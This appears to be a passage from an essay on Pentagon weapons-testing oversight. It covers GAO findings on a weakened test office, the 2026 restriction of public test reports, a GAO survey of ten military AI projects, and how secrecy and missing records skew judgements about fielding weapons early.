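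GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity. Staff had taken on more programmes, some in fields they didn't know. The end of a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Staff said the cuts raised the risk that weapons would reach soldiers with "undocumented operational shortfalls".

GAO reported a risk here, not a case in which a faulty weapon had got through undetected. That is mildly reassuring, but faults can go unrecorded, as the Mark 14's depth error did in Newport's records.

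The office barely covered many newer weapons even before their tests began. The Pentagon can buy weapons through a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 projects on that route, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them. Staff feared that the services might use the route to avoid operational tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee these projects.

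Testing can be made faster without doing less of it. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared the Pentagon's test policies with the methods of companies that get complex products to market quickly. Those companies involve testers early, test repeatedly as the design changes and keep asking users for feedback. The policies that govern most of the Pentagon's weapons spending largely left these practices out.

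GAO made 13 recommendations, and in March 2026 all of them were still open. The Pentagon and the services fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, which would have required the Navy's testers to set out how they would get continuing feedback from users. The Navy said it would instead recommend that programme managers invite fleet representatives to their test meetings. That may be enough, but the Mark 14's history suggests that the Navy should make listening to the fleet compulsory.

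### Withdrawing the test reports

On 30 July 2026 the office's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports. Readers now need a military access card, which the government issues only after an FBI background check, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The reports often described weapons that worked badly or broke down too frequently. Much of what outsiders know about the Gray Eagle drone and the Navy's minehunter comes from the office's published findings.

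The Pentagon said that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". This is a reasonable worry. One report might mention that a radar struggles in heavy rain, and another that its operators need 20 minutes to restart it. Neither fact is very useful alone, but an enemy who knows both could plan an attack around them. AI makes it easy to search thousands of pages for such pairs.

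Restricting the old reports probably does little to prevent this, because foreign governments had years to download them and the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has put copies online (POGO 2026). The restriction will matter more if it also applies to future reports, because those would describe faults that no foreign government has read about yet.

The law may limit how much the Pentagon can withhold. According to the letter from Warren and Norcross, if the annual report is classified or controlled, the director must also send Congress an unclassified version that needs no special handling. Members of Congress could presumably publish that version. But the officials who write it may leave out more than they used to, and readers can't tell whether a section is short because the weapon had few problems or because the officials left them out.

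Other sources have also become harder to get. Earlier in 2026, defence officials blocked the public release of GAO's annual report on the F-35 fighter for the first time in more than 20 years. The Pentagon restricted its online library of technical reports after a memorandum of 4 August, according to the American Historical Association's *AHA Advocates Against Restriction of Public Access* (2026).

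Secrecy can hide a fault from the people who need to fix it. *Torpedoes* blames secrecy for hiding defects from the officials who made the rules for using torpedoes, and says some foreign powers already knew about those defects. The 2026 restriction is less severe, because officials and officers with access cards can still read the reports. But it shuts out reporters, most academics, and engineers at companies that don't work for the military, some of whom might have recognised a problem they had seen before.

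The Pentagon could publish how often a weapon failed and whether the failures endangered its users, while keeping dangerous details such as radio frequencies and weather conditions secret. Even a failure rate helps an enemy a little, by showing which weapons to fear less. But I think the public's interest in knowing the rate usually outweighs that help when a weapon might kill civilians or its own side.

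### A survey of ten military AI projects

In October 2026 GAO published a survey of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. They included tools that identify targets automatically, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives the main results. Six of the ten officials who answered said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their project's requirements didn't align with the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after it entered service.

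The six who had found risks may be running the better projects. Any system that identifies targets carries some risk in operation, so a team that has found none may not have looked very hard. The three who didn't know about monitoring worry me more, since a fault that appears only in use can go unnoticed if nobody is watching.

The survey can't show how common these problems are. GAO did not choose the ten projects at random, and some were at an early stage. Even in a random sample, three out of ten would be consistent with a rate of about 7% to 65% across all projects. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026) notes that most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to apply the principles. The principles come from a 2021 memorandum that is not a binding instruction, so a team could ignore a principle without breaking a rule.

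The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which should help these teams, had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. A council that coordinates the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By April 2026 the Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its responsible AI plan, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

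GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, according to a GAO representative.

### What missing records do to the comparison

Analysts can estimate the harm from delay with only a few assumptions, such as how many soldiers die each month and how many a new weapon would save. But they need records of what the weapon did wrong to estimate the harm from fielding it too early. When those records are secret, it is harder to argue for waiting than for going ahead.

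Unrecorded deaths can change a decision, as in the case of the anti-drone gun. If the faulty gun killed one friendly pilot or civilian a month, early fielding saved a net 78 people over the year, compared with 81 for testing first. But if only two of the six deaths it caused are recorded, early fielding appears to save 82, so the army wrongly chooses it over testing first.

Any deaths missing from the records would probably be those of civilians. An air force notices when a pilot doesn't return and will want to know why, but if the gun's stray shells hit a village behind enemy lines, the army may never learn that anyone died there. So an honest official who compares the recorded deaths could still be badly wrong about the total.

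Fewer testers can also make weapons look better. Suppose ten out of 100 weapons have a serious fault. A well-staffed office that examines all of them might find eight of the faults. An office that examines only half of the weapons, and finds three in five of the faults among those, would typically find three. The number of known faults would be less than half as high, even though the weapons were the same.

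People can corrupt the records even without official secrecy. When the Navy refused to let submarine captains switch off the magnetic exploder, some did it anyway. They then had to fire more torpedoes at each target than they could openly justify, so they exaggerated the size of the ships in their reports. Anyone who used those reports to judge the exploder would have credited it with ships that sank while it was switched off. A commander today who quietly disables an unreliable autonomous mode could make it look successful in the same way.

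Secrecy can hide a weapon's successes as well. If a counter-drone gun stops 40 attacks on a base, the base commander may not want the enemy to know, while everyone will hear about the one time it hits a friendly helicopter. An outsider who counted only news reports would think the gun was much worse than it is. But a developer who wants another contract has a strong reason to get the successes declassified, while only the people hurt by the failures have a similar reason to publicise them.

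Both problems would be smaller if the army recorded every use of the weapon, including those in which nothing went wrong, and let someone outside the programme check the count. The minehunter's history shows why an outsider should check, since the Navy's own count made the vehicle look six times as reliable as the test office's did.
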